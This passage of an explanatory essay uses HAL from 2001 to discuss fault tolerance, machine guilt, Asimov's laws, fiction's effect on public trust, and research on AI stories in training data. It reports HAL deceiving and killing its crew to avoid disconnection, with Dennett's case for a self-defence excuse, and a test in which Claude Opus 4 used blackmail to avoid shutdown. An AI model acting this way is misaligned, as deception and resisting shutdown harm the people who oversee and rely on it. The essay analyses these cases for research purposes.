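The computer on Earth had the same design and the same antenna data as HAL but reached a different answer, so the data alone probably did not trigger a design error. A broken part in HAL would explain the difference. So would a design error that appears only in a computer that has spent months deceiving its crew, which is the kind of fault the 2004 taxonomy calls elusive. The explanations can also be combined, since the officials' orders might have activated an otherwise dormant weakness in HAL's design.

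### Would more computers have saved the crew?

Engineers often protect a system from broken parts by running several copies and comparing their answers. Two copies can reveal that something is wrong but not which of them is wrong, and this is the position of Bowman and Poole when HAL and its twin disagree. Three copies can vote. If each gives a wrong answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

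3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is one in 1,000, this comes to about three in a million. But if all three share a design error that affects one decision in 1,000, they will be wrong together, and voting will not reduce the risk.

Time magazine compared HAL with STAR, a self-repairing computer that Algirdas Avižienis, later the 2004 taxonomy's first author, built at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. STAR was a prototype for spacecraft that would spend up to 11 years travelling to the outer planets. It had ten kinds of unit, with spares for some of them. A monitoring unit checked the coded messages between the others. If it detected an error, it had the suspect unit repeat the task, and it switched to a spare if the error persisted. The monitoring unit itself consisted of three parts that voted, and the majority could replace a part that kept disagreeing.

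In one test, engineers briefly cut the power while STAR was playing blackjack, and it resumed the game where it had stopped. Time magazine noted that STAR could not survive a burst of failures that destroyed parts faster than STAR could replace them. NASA later cancelled the missions, and STAR never flew.

Time magazine thought STAR rivalled HAL because STAR could diagnose its own flaws. The comparison gives HAL too much credit, because HAL never finds a flaw in itself. STAR was far less intelligent than HAL but better protected against broken parts. However, STAR's voting would not have resolved a conflict between its instructions.

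*HAL's Legacy* (1997), a collection of essays that David Stork edited, includes a chapter on fault tolerance by the engineer Ravishankar Iyer. He took HAL's boast, "Foolproof and Incapable of Error", for his title and added a question mark. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991) had earlier surveyed the methods that engineers use to tolerate faults. They trace the field to John von Neumann's work on how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Software faults need other methods:

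- Design diversity means having separate teams write different programs for the same job, in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes.
- A recovery block checks a program's result and tries another version if the result is unacceptable.
- Checkpointing saves the state of a computer so that it can return to that state after an error.

Design diversity might have helped if HAL's program was at fault. If its orders conflicted, someone had to change them, because checkpointing would have returned HAL to an earlier state with the same orders in its memory.

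Redundancy also partly worked in the film, since HAL's twin on Earth revealed the problem before anyone died. But the twin could only send a message, and could not switch HAL off the way STAR's monitor could switch off a faulty unit. Poole says HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations. He and Bowman want to cut off its higher functions, keep the simple automatic systems running and let a computer on Earth direct the mission. *Discovery* therefore had something like the simple backup used in run-time assurance, but HAL could obstruct any attempt to switch to it.

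Kubrick considered putting a second computer on the ship. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* quotes a draft in which another HAL tells Bowman to go ahead and disconnect the first because it has become "dangerously unreliable". The second computer would have supported Bowman's decision, but he would still have had to reach the first one's modules to disconnect it.

### Could HAL be guilty?

Dennett asks whether HAL could be guilty of murder, which in English and American law requires a guilty state of mind as well as a death. That state of mind can be a purpose or a belief and does not require emotion. Dennett thinks some computers already have simple purposes and beliefs. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue attacked Garry Kasparov's king because it was trying to win.

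In Dennett's view, Deep Blue could not be morally responsible because it had no beliefs about its own beliefs or desires about its own desires. HAL seems to have both. It says it has never seen anything quite like the AE-35 problem, which means it notices its own surprise. It also says it cannot put certain suspicions out of its mind.

Dennett then considers possible excuses. If a broken part or the stress of the mission had unbalanced HAL, a court should treat it as it would a person with diminished responsibility. If its training had left it unable to respond to reasons, it would resemble a victim of brainwashing. HAL could also plead duress, because Bowman planned to disconnect it and it may not have known that he could reverse this. Dennett thinks this ignorance might justify self-defence.

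That last excuse covers the attacks on Bowman and Poole better than the deaths of the three hibernating astronauts, who had not threatened HAL and did not know about the plan. To excuse those deaths, HAL's lawyer would have to argue, as Dennett also suggests, that HAL believed the mission mattered more than anything else, and many courts would find that argument alarming from a human defendant.

The analysis depends on which explanation of the failure is right. Even if HAL were guilty, the officials who gave it conflicting orders could share the blame, much as an employer can for an employee's crime.

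### Turing's remark about infallible machines

Dennett considers HAL's claim to be infallible the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves work by ignoring many possibilities, such as looking for lost keys first where you think you dropped them. A computer that uses heuristics will sometimes ignore the right answer, so it may be extremely reliable but cannot be infallible.

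HAL may make a mistake on screen while playing chess with Poole. It announces the move "queen to bishop three", but according to Filmsite it should have said "bishop six". Poole looks at the board for a moment, agrees that he has lost and resigns.

To support his point, Dennett quotes Alan Turing's remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Dennett dates it to 1946, but it comes from *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls this the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The wrong year may come from a 1986 book that reprints the lecture and whose title, according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, begins *A. M. Turing's Ace Report of 1946*.

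Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. In some logical systems, no machine can correctly tell, for every formula, whether it has a proof. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. The objection was that a mathematician would keep inventing new methods of proof and eventually decide. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try out new methods, and that it is only fair to let a machine do the same.

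The theorem rules out a machine that answers every such question correctly, but not one that is right whenever it answers. A program could search through all possible proofs one by one and call a formula provable only when it found a proof. It would never be wrong, but it might search forever if no proof existed.

Turing's remark was about whether an intelligent machine can be infallible, not about broken components or how often such a machine has to be wrong. A machine that made one error in a billion decisions would be fallible in his sense and more dependable than any person. His remark is a good reply to someone who demands perfection, but it is not a reason to expect intelligent machines to be unreliable.

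HAL's case suggests that designers have to choose between missing more faults and raising more false alarms. If HAL had reported only faults it could confirm, it would have missed some parts that were about to fail. Reporting suspected faults as well would have caught more of those parts but sometimes raised a false alarm. In the film, HAL presented what may have been a false alarm as a certainty.

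### How Asimov's robots fail

In an early draft of *2001*, the computer was a robot called Socrates. When a man ordered it to turn off the oxygen of two people in hibernation, it refused and cited Asimov's First Law of Robotics. Asimov's robots have three such laws built into them:

1. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm.
2. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
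3. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Many of Asimov's plots depend on how the laws go wrong, though readers sometimes take them as a recipe for safe robots. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually and do not mention the danger to themselves. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law. Near the selenium, a chemical danger pushes it back while the order pulls it forward. It circles the selenium, talking nonsense, until one of the men puts himself in danger and the First Law overrides the rest.

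Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 10 at any distance, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 1,000 divided by the distance in metres. The two balance at 100 metres. If the men had given the order twice as firmly, Speedy would have stopped at 50 metres and still not reached the selenium.

The laws as written would not cause this, because the second always takes priority over the third. Speedy fails because its makers implemented that strict ranking as strengths that can balance each other. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, this mismatch is the fault, and it stays dormant until a weakly worded order puts the robot in serious danger. A proof that the written laws never leave a robot stuck would therefore not apply to Speedy.

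In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers briefly expose themselves to mild radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. So the manufacturer supplies some robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but does not require them to prevent harm. An angry researcher tells one of these robots to "go lose yourself", and it obeys by hiding among 62 normal robots that look identical.

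The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains why the change is dangerous. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not break its law. It could then decide not to catch the weight, which would not break its law either. Calvin tests the robots by staging an accident and watching which one fails to help, but the lost robot copies the others.

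The manufacturer solved a real problem by deleting one clause. The normal robots' safety record, however, was no evidence about the altered ones.

### Laws for the people who deploy robots

In 2009 two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, argued that Asimov's laws put the duty of safety in the wrong place. Courts treat a robot as a product, so its owner or manufacturer has to answer for the harm it does. Robots at the time also could not reliably recognise people, let alone work out what might hurt them. Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements:

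1. People must not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and this does not conflict with the first two laws.

Under Murphy and Woods's second law, a hospital robot might obey a nurse, ask a visitor to get the nurse's permission and ignore a hacker. Their third law requires designers to plan for handovers of control. Murphy and Woods noted that robots often had no built-in response to a lost radio signal, such as stopping or returning home, although designers knew that signals fail. They also observed that a robot with more autonomy has to coordinate better with people, because it needs to recognise when someone else should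 take control.

Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) quotes Woods's complaint that our cultural view of robots has always been "anti-people, pro-robot". HAL takes this view when it blames human error. Under Murphy and Woods's laws, the main failure on *Discovery* came before launch, when officials put a computer in charge of five lives without checking how it would handle secret orders and left the crew no safe way to take control from it.

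The IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both sets of laws assume a robot can make moral decisions. This is a fair objection to Asimov's laws but less so to the replacements, since the first replacement law applies only to people. The second requires some judgement about what suits each person's role, although a designer could make many of those choices in advance. A bigger weakness is that "the highest standards" may not exist yet for a new kind of machine, and the replacement laws do not set an acceptable failure rate.

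### What a story can prove

TARS, a robot in Christopher Nolan's film *Interstellar* (2014), is a dependable counterpart to HAL. The crew can adjust its honesty and humour. An astronaut called Mann tries to seize their spacecraft, but TARS does not trust him and has disabled the automatic docking system. Mann docks badly by hand and dies in the resulting explosion.

HAL and TARS both keep an astronaut from getting safely into a spacecraft, apparently without orders to do so. Audiences condemn HAL and approve of TARS because they have seen that Bowman is harmless and Mann is dangerous. A screenwriter can decide that a machine's judgement is correct, but the owners of a real machine have to estimate how often its judgement will be correct, and neither film helps them do that.

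Stories also over-represent failure, since a computer that runs a ship safely for nine months gives a writer little to write about. The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", which aired in March 1968, a few weeks before *2001* opened, also featured a computer that takes control of a ship and goes wrong. Writers would choose a voyage like *Discovery*'s even if only one real voyage in 1,000 ended that way. Kubrick and Clarke could have written the same story whether real computers would fail every day or once in 1,000 years, so the story is not evidence of how often they fail.

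Fiction is also an unreliable guide to what machines will be able to do. In *Hal, the Computer*, Boyd looks back at the forecasts in *HAL's Legacy* and concludes that early AI researchers were far too optimistic. His main example is speech recognition, which was still very difficult for computers when he wrote. Programs now transcribe speech routinely. Filmsite calls HAL's lip-reading technologically implausible, but researchers have since trained programs to read lips.

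A story can still alert an engineer to a way for a machine to fail that she has overlooked, whether or not it makes the public more afraid of computers. She may list broken parts and programming mistakes as hazards for a ship's computer but omit contradictory orders. Clarke's explanation of HAL's breakdown gives her a good reason to add them.

She can then test how likely that failure is. For example, she might tell an AI agent to answer every user question fully but keep one fact secret, then have users ask about that fact. If the agent never lied or took an unauthorised action in these conversations, she could use the 3/n rule to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. She would need other tests for conflicts that neither she nor any novelist had thought of.

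## Whether fiction changes how far people trust machines

People often say that films such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which intelligent machines try to wipe out humanity, have taught the public to distrust autonomous machines. Supporters of autonomous weapons accuse campaigners who call the weapons "killer robots" of exploiting fears that come from films. Members of the public who took part in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study of AI in medicine, also thought popular culture had given people misconceptions that could frighten them, and one had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films.

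A film might change how much people like robots, what they think machines can do, or which laws they want. These effects don't have to go together. The robot in The Terminator is extremely capable, so a viewer who took the film seriously might overestimate what robots can do and also want to ban them.

### Do people who watch robot films like robots less?

For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. Nearly half were at a London event that screened *Blade Runner*, and the rest answered online.

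People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. The researchers had classed half of the films, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, as unfavourable to robots, but none of these was significantly related to attitudes on its own.

People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which portray robots favourably, had slightly more positive attitudes towards robots. Riek and colleagues say they corrected for testing many films at once, but their published figures would not pass the usual correction for 12 tests, so the results for these three films may be due to chance.

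Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to recall up to three films featuring a robot. Those who recalled more films were less anxious about robots, reportedly even if the film robots were threatening. Recalling sympathetic and humanlike robots was also associated with lower anxiety, according to Penn State, the researchers' university.

Everyone in this survey remembered at least one film, so the survey can't show how people who remember none feel about robots. Someone who can name three films may also have a better memory or more interest in technology than someone who can name one, and either could make a new device less daunting.

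### Why these correlations are weak evidence

People who like robots are more likely to choose films about them. Suppose 100 people like robots, 100 dislike them, and a robot film changes nobody's mind. If 64 of those who like robots and 36 of those who dislike them see the film, then 64% of the audience likes robots, compared with 36% of the people who stayed at home. The correlation between seeing the film and liking robots is 0.28, as strong as the one in the 2011 survey.

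Even if the film made people like robots less, it could seem to do the opposite. If it turned ten of the 64 fans against robots, 54% of the audience would still like them, compared with 36% of everyone else. Riek and colleagues found that people who had seen many robot films were no more hostile to robots than people who had seen few. But they acknowledge that science fiction fans may be more interested in technology in the first place, so their survey can't show that films improve attitudes or that *The Terminator* does no harm.

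### An experiment with one film

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning films to viewers at random. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 students in *Meaning Through Fiction*. Of the students, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, and 27 watched a film without robots, about a time machine.

The students who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of how humanlike robots could help elderly people. The difference was about one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so the film could have raised willingness moderately or lowered it slightly.

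Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. They estimate that this indirect effect raised willingness by 0.30 points. However, random assignment supports only the first step, because a student who already liked the idea of a robot carer could have scored highly on all three measures.

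The film's total effect was also only about half the size of this indirect effect, which implies that the film reduced willingness in other ways. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better may put some people off it. They also accept that a film about dangerous technology might have worse effects than *Robot and Frank*, whose robot is friendly.

### What people expect machines to do

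*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, and people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think so. They were more likely to think AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news.

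The researchers also asked people whether entertainment depicts AI realistically. The table compares those who said yes with those who said no, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Belief | Thought entertainment was realistic | Thought it was unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can carry out surveillance | 45% | 59% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
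| Optimistic about AI's future, among those who were either optimistic or pessimistic | 83% | 64% |

Contrary to the common claim, people who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI. They were also slightly more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues report this difference as significant, but if the two groups in the table held the same views, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

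People who are already optimistic about AI may find friendly film robots more realistic, so it is unclear which belief came first. Viewers also disagree about what the films show. Of those who rated the portrayal of AI in *2001*, 21% called it positive, 19% negative and nearly half mixed.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

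The students described bad futures vividly, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". Yet few students expected the disasters they described, and those who thought them possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of programs such as ChatGPT.

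These interviews suggest that fiction gives people examples but does not convince them that the examples will come true. But the students were a small, unrepresentative group, and being asked to imagine a very bad future naturally brings disaster films to mind. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. An engineer who reports that an AI agent has exceeded its authority might then struggle to be taken seriously.

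Neither study measured the error rate people expected from a machine, which matters more for calibrated trust than whether they think it could take over the world.

### Views on autonomous weapons

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction affects people's views on policy, and described the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so they had science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected the answers.

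Neither the name nor the reminder about films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made their opposition stronger. Their general opposition may not result from what they watched, since people choose what they watch. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that fiction can influence policy views, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But it appeared only among the keenest viewers, and the study reminded them of films they had already seen rather than showing them new ones.

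When the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. This is weak evidence that films had no influence, because people may not know what has influenced them. In Budapest, eight students said science fiction had not affected their views, but seven of them had brought it up without being asked.

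People can also oppose a weapon without doubting that it works. Someone might want to ban autonomous weapons because she expects them to kill very efficiently. This may partly explain why science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's survey but less negative about robots in Riek's.

### Does fiction change whether people rely on machines?

The strongest evidence is that films can give people a clearer picture of what a machine might do. There is some evidence that they affect the policy views of keen science fiction viewers, but little evidence that frightening films make people in general like robots less.

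None of these studies measured whether people relied on a real machine. Riek and colleagues had a real robot at the London event, but visitors filled in the questionnaire before entering the robot's room. In the evacuation experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, whatever films they had seen. To test whether fiction affects reliance, researchers could show a film about a dangerous robot to half of a group of volunteers, then compare how many in each half follow a real robot out of a smoky building.

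### Stories in the text that train AI models

Fiction might also affect how trustworthy machines are. Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI turning against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that predictions of badly behaved AI could come true if a model learns from them how AI is expected to act.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for its model Claude Opus 4's use of blackmail to avoid being shut down in a test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate in such tests from 65% to 19%. The result does not separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. Good stories could also improve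 a model's behaviour even if bad stories had not caused the problem.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models on different mixtures of text, then gave them scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one scenario, a model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. They wrote the extra training documents around scenarios based on articles, and held back a second set of scenarios, based on textbooks, to test whether the effects carried over.

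| Training text | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which lasted through later training meant to make the models helpful and safe. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the article scenarios and none on the textbook ones. After the later training, the model trained on these documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

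A model choosing at random would make harmful choices 50% of the time, so the 45% and 51% scores may partly reflect how weak these models were. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than the work of an AI agent.

Tice and colleagues also trained models on stories about good AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but the stories worked much less well than the documents about specific scenarios. They suggest that too much of a story is plot and scenery, or that their small models could not apply its lessons to very different situations. They did not test stories about dangerous AI separately from other writing on the subject, so the experiment cannot show whether training on stories about HAL makes a model behave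 worse.
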